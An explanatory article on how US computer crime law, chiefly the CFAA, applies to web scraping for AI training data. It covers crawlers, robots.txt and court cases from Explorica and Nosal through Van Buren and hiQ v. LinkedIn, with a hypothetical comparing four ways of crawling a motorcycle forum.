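# Computer Crime Laws and the Scraping of Data to Build AI Models

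## How AI developers gather web data and which laws can stop them

Computer crime statutes make it an offence to enter a computer, or to take or damage the data on it, without permission. Legislators wrote them with hackers in mind. The main federal statute in the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), dates from 1984, before the web existed. Web scraping is the bulk copying of data from websites by an automated program called a crawler or scraper, and developers of AI models depend on it for much of their training data. A scraper sends requests to other people's computers and copies the data they return, sometimes against the owner's stated wishes. Website owners, and in some countries prosecutors, have therefore tried to apply hacking laws to scraping. Courts in the United States, Europe and East Asia have not agreed on whether those laws apply, and much of the disagreement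 is about technical details, namely who sent the request and what barriers it met.

### How web pages reach a model

A crawler requests web pages much as a browser does, but automatically. It stores what the server sends back, picks out the links and requests those in turn. *Web Scraping for Research* (Brown, Gruen and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to the World Wide Web Wanderer, a program that researchers at MIT wrote in 1993 to measure how fast the web was growing.

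Many AI developers run their own crawlers. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect pages for training, and Anthropic uses ClaudeBot. Both crawlers give their names with each request, and the companies publish the IP addresses that the requests come from, so a site can recognise them. Anthropic's *Model training notice* limits ClaudeBot to pages that anyone browsing the internet can open.

A developer can also pay someone else to collect data. Anthropic's notice lists datasets that the company buys or obtains by agreement, alongside its own crawling, and Brown and colleagues note that some firms sell scraped data as their product. Buyers still face legal risk. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, data owners have sued, or threatened to sue, buyers of scraped data as well as the scrapers. The firm advises buyers to get a written assurance that the seller did not circumvent any technical measure, and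 a promise to cover losses if it did.

Much of the text used to train AI models comes from Common Crawl, a foundation that crawls the web and publishes the results as a free public archive. Its November 2026 archive holds 2.2 billion pages, or about 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content. Developers usually filter the archive before training on it, and some publish their filtered versions for others to use. Common Crawl lists several of these, including Google's C4, which Google used to train its T5 models, and RefinedWeb, which the Technology Innovation Institute used to build Falcon. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) records the discussions at a 2024 meeting of engineers, publishers and AI companies, where participants described the use of third-party crawl data as very common. This matters for computer crime law because a developer that downloads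 the archive never contacts the original sites, so if anyone accessed those sites' computers without permission, it was Common Crawl.

The last route gives a model web data without training it on that data. When someone asks a chatbot about a recent event, the system may fetch a web page and add its text to the question so that the model can use it to answer. OpenAI does this with a separate program, ChatGPT-User, and Anthropic with Claude-User. OpenAI warns site owners that "robots.txt rules may not apply" because a person initiates these requests, whereas Anthropic says that all its bots follow robots.txt.

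### Requests and barriers

Robots.txt is a plain text file at the top level of a website. Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed the convention in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version in 2022. The site owner writes groups of rules, each headed by the name of a crawler:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
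Disallow: /
Allow: /rules/
```

A crawler that follows the standard downloads this file before anything else and looks for the group of rules with its own name. If there is none, it follows the group marked with an asterisk, which applies to any crawler. If that group is also missing, no rules apply. When two rules conflict, the one with the longer, more specific path applies. GPTBot may therefore fetch only the pages under /rules/ on this site.

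Compliance with robots.txt depends on the crawler's operator, because the server sends the page whether or not the visitor has read the file. *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the 2022 standard by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, states, "These rules are not a form of access authorization." It also warns that listing forbidden paths makes them public, and it recommends a real security measure, such as a password, for controlling access. The quoted sentence could help a defendant, but it does not settle the legal question, because engineers who write a standard do not decide what permission means in a criminal statute.

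Until recently, site owners who wanted to opt out of AI training had to name each company's crawler separately. According to the specification.website page *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, about 13% of 668,523 sites sampled in September 2026 had rules of this kind. On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a shared instruction. The site owner writes one group of rules under a common label for AI training, and every participating company applies it. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, Microsoft starts on February 1, 2027, Google plans to start early that year, and OpenAI has set no date. Anthropic says it has already begun to recognise the signal and is extending it across its services. A single refusal can now reach several companies, but it is still only a request, and OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites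 to express AI training preferences* describes the scheme as a "voluntary effort".

Terms of service are the contract conditions that a site sets for its visitors or account holders, and most social media companies use them to forbid automated collection. They do not technically block requests, and their legal force depends on whether the scraper agreed to them. US courts generally enforce "clickwrap" terms, which a user accepts by ticking a box or pressing a button. "Browsewrap" terms claim to bind anyone who uses the site. To enforce these, courts require proof that the visitor knew of the terms, or that the site displayed them conspicuously and the visitor did something that clearly showed agreement.

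Three other measures do make the server withhold a page. The first is a block, in which the server, or a security company in front of it, refuses requests from listed addresses or from crawlers that declare a certain name. A block works until the crawler's operator changes the address or name. The second is a CAPTCHA, a test meant to let people through and keep programs out, which the visitor must pass to see the page. The third is a login, which requires a valid username and password. Nottingham and Krishnan group selective blocking with paywalls as "active mechanisms", and put robots.txt and terms of service among the "declarative" ones.

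Paywalls are harder to classify than that grouping suggests. Some require a login. On many news sites, however, the server sends the full article to everybody, and a script in the reader's browser hides it from non-subscribers. A crawler that runs no scripts keeps the whole text. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* describes this as circumvention by Common Crawl. Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl, answering a question from Nayak (2025) in *Inquiry Regarding Web Crawling Practices and Access Permissions*, had earlier given a different account: the crawler obeys robots.txt, never tries to log in, and cannot detect a paywall that exists only in a script. Both descriptions fit the same technical facts. Whether a crawler circumvents a barrier when it never runs the script is a legal question, and much of the case law on scraping addresses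 similar questions.

### The kinds of law a scraper can meet

Copyright law gives authors control over the copying of their works, and a crawler copies every page it stores. In the United States, a developer can argue that its copying is fair use, a defence that depends on factors including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Anti-circumvention law instead protects the technical measures that control access to a copyrighted work, and Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing them. Contract law lets a site enforce its terms of service against those who accepted them, but the site must show a valid agreement, a breach and resulting damage.

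Trespass to chattels is a common-law claim for interference with someone's movable property. US courts have extended it to servers, but the owner must show that the scraper damaged the system or impaired its operation. Data protection law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, applies when the pages contain information about people, and can apply even if those people made the information public.

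Robots.txt may yet acquire some legal force through these other routes. Chang and He (2025), in *The Liabilities of Robots.txt*, argue that the file can work as a one-sided contract offer, which an operator accepts by sending a crawler that reads the site's conditions and then takes its pages. They compare this to a driver accepting a car park's terms by putting a coin in the machine, but concede that only litigation can settle the point. The argument looks weakest for a crawler that never reads the file, since its operator could say that it never saw the offer.

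Computer crime law differs from all of these because it punishes the entry or the taking of the data, so the offence is complete before anyone trains a model. A company that broke into a site and then deleted every page unread could still be guilty. A company that entered with permission does not commit a computer crime because its model later competes with the site, although it may well have a copyright problem. Individuals can also be punished. An engineer who ran the crawler can go to prison, and the state can prosecute whether or not the website would have sued. Copyright and anti-circumvention statutes have criminal provisions too, but in the United States the disputes over AI training have mostly been civil suits between companies.

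### The offence in the CFAA and the four questions

The most important part of the CFAA for scraping is 18 U.S.C. 1030(a)(2)(C). As printed in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, it applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and so obtains "information from any protected computer". Practically every web server is a protected computer, because the term includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, even one outside the United States.

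A first offence carries up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, if the act furthered another crime or a tort, or if the information was worth more than $5,000. A commercial AI developer would probably meet the first of these conditions.

Every statute of this type leaves courts with the same four questions.

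1. What counts as access? A web server answers whoever writes to it, so a court could treat every request as access, or only a request that gets through some kind of gate. The CFAA does not define the word.
2. What makes the access unauthorized? Permission might depend on technical barriers, on a written notice from the owner, or on the terms of service. The CFAA does not define "authorization" either. It does define "exceeds authorized access", as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that one "is not entitled so to obtain or alter", which moves the difficulty on to the word "entitled". US courts have fought over these phrases for decades.
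3. Must the offender overcome a security measure? The text of 1030(a)(2)(C) mentions none. Some statutes in other countries make it part of the offence.
4. Must anyone suffer harm? For the US crime, no: obtaining the information is enough. For a private lawsuit under the same statute, yes.

Subsection (g) lets any person who suffers "damage or loss" through a violation sue for compensation and for a court order to stop. The conduct must involve one of five listed kinds of harm, and website owners normally rely on a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. This test is separate from the $5,000 threshold that raises the prison term, which concerns the value of the information taken. Loss means the victim's reasonable costs, such as those of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system, together with revenue lost because service was interrupted. The definition does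 not list the licence fee that a site might have charged for its data. The owner has two years to sue, from the act or from the discovery of the damage. If the $5,000 loss is the only listed harm, the owner can recover only economic damages.

Brown and colleagues note that most of the statute's growth has been on this civil side. Because a civil claim requires a violation of the same section that prosecutors enforce, a judge's decision about what "without authorization" means in a dispute between two companies also bears on who can go to prison.

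### Four crawls of one forum

Suppose an AI developer wants 100,000 pages from a motorcycle repair forum. Downloading them at one request per second takes a little under 28 hours. The resulting dataset is small for the field, since Common Crawl's November archive is about 22,000 times larger. The developer can get the pages in four ways.

| Crawl | What the forum does | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
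| A | Leaves its threads open to every visitor and makes no objection | Crawls them under its own name |
| B | Leaves the threads open, but sends a letter demanding that the developer stop | Reads the letter and carries on |
| C | Blocks the crawler's addresses and puts a CAPTCHA in front of the threads | Switches to new addresses, disguises the crawler as an ordinary browser and solves the CAPTCHAs by software |
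| D | Keeps the threads behind a login, with account terms that forbid scraping | Opens a free account, ticks the box to accept the terms and runs the crawler through the account |

A forum whose only objection is to name the crawler in robots.txt falls somewhere between A and B, because the developer's staff may never have looked at that file.

In all four crawls, the developer ends up with the same 100,000 pages and trains the same model on them, so the basic copyright question of whether it may copy those posts for training is much the same. The crawls differ in how the developer gets access, which is the part that computer crime law governs. Copyright may also be of little use to the forum, because its members wrote the posts and usually keep the rights in them. When the discussion site Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for allegedly using its data without permission, it relied on contract,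 trespass and unjust enrichment. Ropes & Gray explain that Reddit brought no copyright claim because it does not own the copyright in its users' posts.

The crawls are not lettered in order of seriousness. In crawl C, the developer gets past a technical barrier but may never have agreed to anything. In crawl D, the developer logs in with a password the forum issued, so it gets past no barrier, but it breaks a promise it made to get access. A court that focuses on technical barriers will consider C more serious, while a court that focuses on the owner's stated terms may convict on D.

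## 1984 to 2016: US hacking law is applied to scrapers

Congress never settled which of those two courts would be right. It put the words "without authorization" into the first version of the statute, in 1984, which covered only defence and foreign policy secrets, the records of banks and credit agencies, and government computers. In *United States v. Nosal* (2012), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, concluded that Congress was mainly concerned with people who broke into other people's systems. The committee reports of the 1980s are less helpful on public websites. They compare hacking to trespass in some places and discuss protecting private information in others.

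In 1986 Congress narrowed the law as it applied to people who had permission to use a computer. The original text made it an offence for them to use the computer "for purposes to which such authorization does not extend". Congress replaced this with the current phrase, "exceeds authorized access", and defined it without mentioning purposes. Senators Charles Mathias and Patrick Leahy of the Judiciary Committee called the old wording one of the "murkier grounds of liability", because an employee's access to the same data could be legitimate in some circumstances and criminal in others.

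Congress amended the statute in 1994 to give victims the right to sue. In 1996 it extended the offence of obtaining information, which had covered only financial and credit records, to information from any "protected computer", a term that included practically every web server. The Senate's 1996 report explained why victims should recover for "loss" as well as damage, using the example of a hacker who alters a login program to copy users' passwords, collects them and then restores the program. Nothing would be broken, but every user would need a new password and the owner would have to pay staff to secure the system again. That reasoning later helped website owners, because scrapers usually break nothing either.

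When companies began to sue scrapers, courts had to decide for themselves whether permission depended on a contract, a written notice or a technical barrier. Most scraping disputes involve more than one of these, so it matters which one the judges treated as decisive.

### Breach of a contract or a policy

EF, a student travel company, published its tour prices on an open website. In 2000 several of its former employees were working for a new competitor, Explorica. Explorica's vice president, Philip Gormley, wanted to undercut EF. He considered typing in the prices from EF's brochures, but instead hired a consultancy, Zefer, which wrote a scraper in three days. The scraper sent more than 30,000 requests and collected 60,000 lines of data. EF learned of the scraping about a year and a half later, through a separate lawsuit.

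The trial judge ordered Explorica to stop, reasoning that access is unauthorized when it falls outside the "reasonable expectations" of the site's owner and its ordinary users. In *EF Cultural Travel BV v. Explorica, Inc.* (2001), the First Circuit, the appeals court whose region includes Massachusetts, upheld the order on a narrower ground. Gormley had signed a confidentiality agreement while he worked for EF. He had then explained to Zefer how the site worked, including the codes for tours and departure cities that appeared in its page addresses and meant nothing to outsiders. The judges accepted that a stranger could in theory have worked out the codes by repeated searching, but still found that Explorica had probably exceeded its authorized access, because Gormley had probably broken his agreement. They did not decide whether using a scraper was enough on its own.

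The court was more generous to website owners on loss. EF had paid $20,944.92 to find out whether the scraper had harmed its site, and learned that it had not. The court still counted the money as a loss, which put EF well over the $5,000 threshold.

Explorica is a weak precedent against ordinary scrapers, because the contract was an employee's promise and not a website's terms. In Zefer's later, separate appeal, the First Circuit rejected the trial judge's test but kept the order in place on narrow grounds, according to Mondaq's *Circuit Court Rejects Reasonable Expectations Test* (2003). However, the law firm Finnegan notes that the judges also said an "explicit statement on the website restricting access" could be enough to show a lack of authorization. In that region, copying data from a website with such a statement could therefore be a federal offence.

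Other appeals courts reached similar results in cases about employees. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, upheld the conviction of a Citigroup employee who used customer records for fraud. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Georgia and Florida, upheld the conviction of a Social Security employee who looked up former girlfriends and women he hoped to date. Both had permission to use the computers but broke their employers' rules about acceptable reasons for looking up records. The Seventh Circuit, in Chicago, had gone further and treated disloyalty to an employer as enough to end permission.

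The Ninth Circuit refused to follow them. David Nosal had left the recruitment firm Korn/Ferry and persuaded former colleagues to help him start a competitor. They used their own logins to download names and contact details from a confidential database, which company policy forbade them to disclose. Prosecutors charged Nosal with helping them exceed authorized access. In 2012 nine of eleven judges affirmed the dismissal of those charges, holding that the phrase "exceeds authorized access" covers violations of limits on access to information but not limits on its use.

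The judges' main argument came from the structure of the statute. The charge against Nosal required an intent to defraud, but the phrase "exceeds authorized access" also appears in section 1030(a)(2)(C), which has no such requirement. If breaking a policy counted as exceeding authorized access in one provision, it would count in the other, and anyone who read the sports news at work against company rules would commit a federal crime. So would a dating site user who lied about his height. The government promised not to prosecute trivial cases, but the judges replied that it had already prosecuted a woman for breaking the rules of the social network MySpace by posing as a teenage boy to bully her daughter's classmate.

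The two dissenting judges thought these examples had nothing to do with the case, because Nosal's colleagues allegedly knew the rules and meant to defraud their employer. They compared the colleagues to a bank teller, who may handle the bank's money but may not take it home. The comparison fairly describes what the colleagues allegedly did, but it does not answer the structural argument. The dissenters proposed to deal with the harmless cases if a prosecutor ever brought one, which would leave everyone else unsure until then whether they were breaking the law.

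Until the Supreme Court resolved the split in 2021, a scraper that logged in with a valid account and broke the site's terms had a good defence in San Francisco and a much weaker one in Atlanta.

### Written notices and technical barriers

The Nosal judges described hacking as "the circumvention of technological access barriers". This suggests that permission depends on what the computer allows rather than on what its owner writes. Two disputes in California tested the idea. In each, the website's owner sent the scraper a letter and blocked its IP addresses, and the scraper evaded the block.

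3Taps copied every listing on the classified advertising site Craigslist as it appeared and sold other companies access to the copies. Craigslist sent 3Taps a letter forbidding it to use the site "for any reason" and blocked its IP addresses. 3Taps kept copying, using new IP addresses and proxy servers to conceal its identity. When Craigslist sued, 3Taps argued that anyone who publishes a page to the world has authorized everyone to read it and cannot then exclude one reader.

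In *Craigslist Inc. v. 3Taps Inc* (2013), Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the first half of that argument but rejected the second. He reasoned that a neighbouring offence covers only "nonpublic" government computers, so Congress knew how to exclude public information and had not done so here. The Ninth Circuit had also held, in a case about an employee, that an owner who grants permission can withdraw it. Breyer compared Craigslist to a shopkeeper who opens the door to everybody but may still ban a disruptive customer.

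Breyer also had to address the concern in Nosal that the law could trap ordinary people. He had already rejected Craigslist's claim that breaking its terms of use was an offence, and he did not change that ruling. He reasoned that a ban on a named company was different because it gives the company one clear rule to follow, and that the average person does not use anonymous proxies to get round a block after receiving a personal letter. Breyer limited his ruling to those facts, including the block, and left harder questions about revoking permission for later cases to decide.

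Techdirt's *Unfortunate Ruling Says Changing Your IP Address Can Be 'Unauthorized Access'* quotes Orin Kerr, a law professor who specialises in computer crime, on whether the letter or the block mattered more. Kerr argued that a letter, like terms of service, only states the owner's wishes. In his view, it can prove that the scraper acted intentionally, but whether the access was unauthorized had to depend on the block. This objection is strong because, although a letter gives the scraper fair warning, that does not explain why the owner's words should define the offence when they appear in a letter but not when they appear in terms of service.

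Three years later the Ninth Circuit nonetheless gave more weight to the letter. Power Ventures ran a site that gathered a person's social media contacts in one place. In December 2008 it offered $100 to the first 100 users who each brought in 100 friends, and with users' consent it sent invitations through their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent a letter on December 1 demanding that it stop, then blocked its IP addresses. Power switched to new addresses and continued, and the campaign sent more than 60,000 emails in all.

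The Ninth Circuit's *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), usually known as *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, held that Power had no authorization after it received Facebook's cease-and-desist letter, though until then it could reasonably have thought that its users' consent was enough. The judges drew two rules from earlier cases. A person violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by accessing a computer after the owner has explicitly revoked permission, and using technical tricks or help from others does not excuse the violation. Breaking a site's terms of use, "without more", does not violate the act.

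The court illustrated the point with a safe deposit box. A customer lends a friend the key, but the friend comes to the bank carrying a shotgun and the bank throws him out. Having the key doesn't entitle him to go back in, because he needs the bank's permission as well as the customer's. Facebook was the bank in this analogy because it owned the servers. Litigants returned to this ruling in 2026, in disputes over AI agents that use websites on a customer's behalf.

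The judges treated the IP address block as supporting evidence. In a footnote, they wrote that bypassing a block would not by itself be unauthorized use, since the person might not know about the block or might think a flatmate on the same address had caused it. In other footnotes, they explained that Facebook's letter counted because it plainly told Power that it could no longer use the site and might be breaking the law, not because it mentioned the terms of use. They also declined to decide whether websites are open to everyone until the owner objects.

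Facebook's staff had spent more than $5,000 worth of time dealing with Power's campaign, which was enough to meet the law's loss requirement. The court also held Power's chief executive, Steven Vachani, personally liable because he had directed the campaign. Power Ventures (2017) asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, citing an article by Kerr whose headline called it a federal crime to visit a website after its owner has forbidden it.

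Earlier in July 2016, the same court had ruled against Nosal on other charges. After he left Korn/Ferry, his associates had accessed its database with a current employee's password. Proskauer's *CFAA Double Feature* (2016) explains that the majority stressed that the firm had categorically revoked their access. The same rule about revoked permission supported both Nosal's criminal conviction and Vachani's civil liability.

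### The prosecutions of Aaron Swartz and Andrew Auernheimer

Aaron Swartz was a programmer, an activist and a fellow at Harvard. In September 2010 he connected a laptop to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) network, as a guest under the name "Gary Host", and began downloading articles from JSTOR, a non-profit archive of academic journals. JSTOR sold subscriptions to universities and made each user agree not to use robots or scrapers.

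According to the federal grand jury's *Superseding Indictment* (2012), JSTOR blocked his IP address and he switched to another. MIT then barred the laptop by its hardware identifier, so he changed the identifier. The downloads impaired JSTOR's computers, and JSTOR cut off all of MIT for several days. In November and December he plugged the laptop directly into the network in a basement wiring closet and downloaded more than two million documents, over a hundred times as many as all of MIT's legitimate users downloaded in the same period. Police arrested him on January 6, 2011.

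Prosecutors charged him that July with wire fraud and computer crimes. The US Department of Justice's *Alleged Hacker Charged with Stealing Over Four Million Documents from MIT Network* (2011) gave the maximum penalty as 35 years in prison and a $1 million fine. In September 2012 the grand jury raised the number of charges to 13. Two were for wire fraud and eleven were under the CFAA: five for computer fraud, five for obtaining information and one for reckless damage.

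The 35 years was a statutory maximum and a poor guide to the sentence he would have received. Ortiz, the chief federal prosecutor in Massachusetts, wrote in *Statement of United States Attorney Carmen M. Ortiz* that her office had never sought the maximum and would have recommended six months in a low-security setting under a plea agreement. According to NECN's *Carmen Ortiz Defends Charges Against Internet Activist* (2013), Swartz's lawyer, Elliot Peters, said that the offer required guilty pleas to all 13 felonies, and that Swartz refused because he did not want to be branded a felon. Peters also said, in Fox News' *Feds dismiss charges against Reddit co-founder Swartz, citing suicide*, that prosecutors would have asked for at least seven years after a trial.

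Swartz killed himself in January 2013, three months before the trial. Prosecutors dropped the charges because of his death, so no court decided whether his access was unauthorized. Peters had planned to argue that it was lawful because MIT kept an open network and Swartz had a right to download from JSTOR.

*Report to the President*, a review for MIT by Abelson, Diamond and colleagues (2013), records that prosecutors pursued the case even though Swartz had settled with JSTOR. A good motive gave him little protection either. Ortiz accepted that there was no evidence he acted for financial gain, and a commercial AI developer could not claim the same. But the case is a poor model for a crawler that reads open pages at a moderate speed, because Swartz used a wiring closet and false names and strained JSTOR's computers.

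The case against Andrew Auernheimer was closer to ordinary scraping. In 2010 AT&T supplied mobile data for Apple's iPad. To save customers typing, its login page filled in their email addresses, which the server looked up using the SIM card serial number in the web address. Daniel Spitler found that changing one digit of the number produced somebody else's email address. He made his browser identify itself as an iPad's, because the server would not respond otherwise, and wrote a program to try one number after another. Auernheimer helped him refine it. In four days they collected 114,000 addresses, and Auernheimer gave the list to a reporter at the news site Gawker.

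A federal jury in New Jersey convicted Auernheimer of conspiring to violate the CFAA and of identity fraud, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison. Auernheimer had been in Arkansas and Spitler in California, and the servers were in Dallas and Atlanta. The government tied the case to New Jersey through about 4,500 of the email addresses, which belonged to people who lived there.

In *United States of America v. Andrew Auernheimer* (2014), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, threw out the conviction because the trial had taken place in the wrong district. The judges explained that the offence consists of accessing a computer and obtaining information, and that neither happened in New Jersey. They did not decide whether the access was a crime, though a footnote observed that there was no evidence of the program breaching a password gate or other code-based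 barrier, and that it had collected information "that AT&T unintentionally published". However, the footnote concerned New Jersey's own computer crime law, which requires such a breach. Auernheimer went free after serving about a year.

His conviction shows that a jury could treat requests to an unprotected web address as a crime, even though nobody had told the defendants to stop. The reversal does little to protect other scrapers, because prosecutors could still have tried him in a district where he or Spitler had worked. The judges' reasoning suggests that they could also have tried him where the servers were, in Texas and Georgia. Those states are in the two circuits that had upheld convictions for breaking an employer's rules. A crawler that collects pages from all over the country connects to servers in many districts, so prosecutors can choose among many places to bring a case.

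### How a cautious lawyer would have advised the developer in 2016

Suppose the developer who wants the motorcycle forum's 100,000 pages had asked for advice at the end of 2016, after the final version of the Power Ventures ruling.

Crawl A, which collected open pages from a site that had not objected, was reasonably safe. Even the judge who ruled against 3Taps agreed that a public site authorizes the public to access it. Crawl A also differed from the AT&T case because a forum publishes its threads on purpose, while AT&T had exposed its customers' addresses by accident. Because of what the First Circuit had written about explicit statements, the lawyer would still have checked the site for a notice against scraping and told the developer to obey robots.txt.

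A lawyer would have advised the developer to stop crawl B after the letter. If it had continued, its executives would have risked personal liability, and the forum could have sued over as little as $5,000 of staff time. The developer had an untested argument for continuing, because Power Ventures concerned a site that required a login, 3Taps had evaded a block as well as ignoring a letter, and the Ninth Circuit had left open how its rule applied to pages that anyone can read.

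Crawl C was the worst of the four. The Ninth Circuit's footnote about address blocks protects people who may not know that a site has shut them out. The developer could have cited it because the forum in this example never sent a letter, but a developer that disguises its crawler and uses software to solve CAPTCHAs plainly does know. Its conduct fits even the Nosal judges' narrow idea of hacking. It also resembles what prosecutors alleged against Swartz, except that he was also accused of entering a wiring closet.

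For crawl D, through an account whose terms forbid scraping, the answer depended on where the case was heard. Breaking the terms was not enough by itself in California, but it might have been in Massachusetts, Texas or Georgia, although the leading cases there concerned employees and former employees. A lawyer who did not know where the forum kept its servers would have advised against the crawl. If the forum closed the account and told the developer in writing that it was no longer welcome, opening a second account would have been dangerous even in California, because the developer would be in the same position as Power Ventures.

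## 2017 to 2025: hiQ v. LinkedIn and Van Buren narrow the US statute

The lawyer's advice in 2016 left untested the argument that the CFAA might not apply to pages anyone can read, even after their owner has told a scraper to stop. In 2017 a small data company called hiQ Labs took that argument to court. Its case against LinkedIn, the professional networking site, lasted five and a half years, and each side won part of it.

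### hiQ v. LinkedIn, 2017 to 2019

hiQ, founded in 2012, sold what it called "people analytics" to large employers. Its bots copied names, job titles, work histories and skills from LinkedIn profiles, and an algorithm turned the data into two products. Keeper predicted which of a client's employees competitors were most likely to recruit, so that the client could offer them a bonus or a better job. Skill Mapper summarised the skills of a whole workforce. Clients included eBay, Capital One and GoDaddy. The scraping covered profiles that members had chosen to show to everybody, including people with no LinkedIn account.

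LinkedIn's robots.txt file barred bots from those pages, except approved crawlers such as Google's, and its security systems slowed or blocked suspicious IP addresses. According to the Ninth Circuit's *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp.* (2022), LinkedIn blocked about 95 million automated scraping attempts a day.

LinkedIn nonetheless tolerated hiQ for some time. LinkedIn employees attended hiQ's conferences from 2015, and one accepted an award there. By 2017, however, LinkedIn was developing Talent Insights, a product similar to Skill Mapper. The Northern District of California's *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022) quotes an internal email that a LinkedIn marketing director wrote after colleagues returned from hiQ's April 2017 conference, in which she described herself as "a big fan of making my job easier by knocking out the competition".

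About a month later, on May 23, LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter demanding that it stop copying data. LinkedIn cited the CFAA, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, California's computer crime statute and the law of trespass, and said it had installed technical measures to keep hiQ out.

hiQ sued first. It argued that LinkedIn was unlawfully interfering with its contracts with clients, which is a wrong under California law, and it asked for an order giving it access. LinkedIn used the CFAA as a defence, reasoning that if the scraping was a federal offence, hiQ could have no state-law right to continue it. The courts therefore considered the statute only as a possible obstacle to hiQ's claim.

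On August 14, 2017, in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. Linkedin Corporation* (2017), Judge Edward Chen of the Northern District of California granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the court decides the case. He ordered LinkedIn to withdraw its letter, remove the barriers that kept hiQ from public profiles and put up no new ones.

The test that Chen applied limits what anyone can conclude from the case. A party seeking a preliminary injunction normally has to show that it is likely to win. In the Ninth Circuit, it need only raise "serious questions" about the merits if the injunction would spare it far more harm than it would cause the other side. hiQ's chief executive said the company would have to close without LinkedIn's data. Chen believed him and applied the lower standard. The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction in September 2019, and LinkedIn asked the Supreme Court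 to take the case.

### Van Buren v. United States

The Supreme Court was then considering a different CFAA case. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a law enforcement database, using his own valid login. The man who paid him was secretly working with the FBI. Police policy allowed officers to use the database only for police work. A jury convicted Van Buren of exceeding his authorized access, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld the conviction, following its earlier decision about the Social Security employee who looked up former girlfriends.

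On June 3, 2021, the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote the opinion, joined by Justices Breyer, Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch and Kavanaugh. Justice Thomas dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Alito. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Court held that a person who is allowed to obtain information on a computer does not break this law by obtaining it for an improper purpose.

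Van Buren clearly had permission to use the computer and obtained information from it, so the dispute was over the definition of "exceeds authorized access", which covers obtaining information that one "is not entitled so to obtain". The government argued that "so" included the circumstances in which the information was obtained, and that Van Buren was not entitled to get a plate record in return for a bribe. Barrett answered that "so" must refer to something already stated in the statute, and that the only manner of obtaining information stated there is using a computer that one has permission to access. On her reading, the question was whether Van Buren could use that computer to get that record at all. An employee who may open one folder but not another commits an offence by taking a file from the forbidden folder, but not by taking a file from the permitted folder for a bad reason.

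Barrett supported this with the structure of the sentence. The words "without authorization" protect computers from outside hackers, who have no permission at all. The words "exceeds authorized access" protect information inside a computer from insiders who enter parts of it that are closed to them. She wrote that liability under both phrases "stems from a gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system or a particular area of it. If an insider's purpose mattered, the two halves of one provision would use different tests.

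Congress had also removed the reference to "purposes" in 1986, and Barrett was unwilling to read it back in. She noted that the statute defines damage and loss in terms of technological harms, such as corrupted files, and that these definitions are a poor fit for the misuse of information by someone with a right to see it. Finally, like the Nosal judges, she worried that on the government's reading "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens are criminals", because so many people break a computer-use policy at work.

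Thomas thought the majority had ignored how people ordinarily use the word "entitled." A valet is entitled to drive a customer's car to the parking space, but not to take it for a joyride. The Nosal dissent made the same point with the example of a bank teller. This reasoning describes property law well, but it makes the scope of a federal crime depend on whatever conditions an owner chooses to attach to access.

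In footnote 8, Barrett left open whether a gate must be technological or can also be a limit in a contract or policy. Orin Kerr had urged the Court to choose the technological test. He said in the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* that the decision "doesn't answer everything". According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Kerr also suggested that Barrett may have needed the footnote to keep her six-vote majority.

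EFF argues that the footnote gives website owners little help. The government had asked the Court to distinguish a rule against *using a database* for private purposes, which it called a limit on access, from a rule against *using information from the database* for private purposes. Barrett refused to make criminal liability depend on such differences in drafting. A site that changes its terms of service from "you may not scrape" to "you may not enter in order to scrape" is relying on the same kind of difference. The argument works well against general terms but is weaker against a letter telling one named company to stay out, because that letter is not a use restriction reworded as a limit on access.

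### How the Ninth Circuit got from gates to public pages

Less than two weeks after Van Buren, the Supreme Court set aside the 2019 ruling in hiQ's favour and told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider it. On April 18, 2022, the Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction again. Much of Judge Marsha Berzon's opinion does not depend on Van Buren.

She asked whether hiQ's scraping became "without authorization" once hiQ received LinkedIn's letter. She reasoned that authorization ordinarily means official permission, and that the statute's wording implies a place people need permission to enter. If everyone may enter without asking and the owner turns one person away, people call that a ban rather than a lack of authorization, because nobody needed authorization to enter.

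She then considered what Congress had meant. A House committee compared the offence to "breaking and entering" in 1984, when the statute covered only certain sensitive computers, none of them open to the public. The Senate committee said the 1996 extension was meant to protect the privacy and confidentiality of information. Berzon concluded that the statute covers only information that the owner has marked as private by requiring some kind of permission. She quoted a 2016 article in which Kerr argued that an authentication requirement, such as a password, divides open spaces from closed ones on the web.

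That gave her three kinds of computer: those open to the public without permission, those that require permission the user has, and those that require permission the user lacks. She brought in Van Buren only after this. The gate is up for a user who has the required permission and down for one who lacks it. A computer hosting public web pages, in her words, "has erected no gates to lift or lower in the first place", so she reasoned that the concept of unauthorized access does not apply to it.

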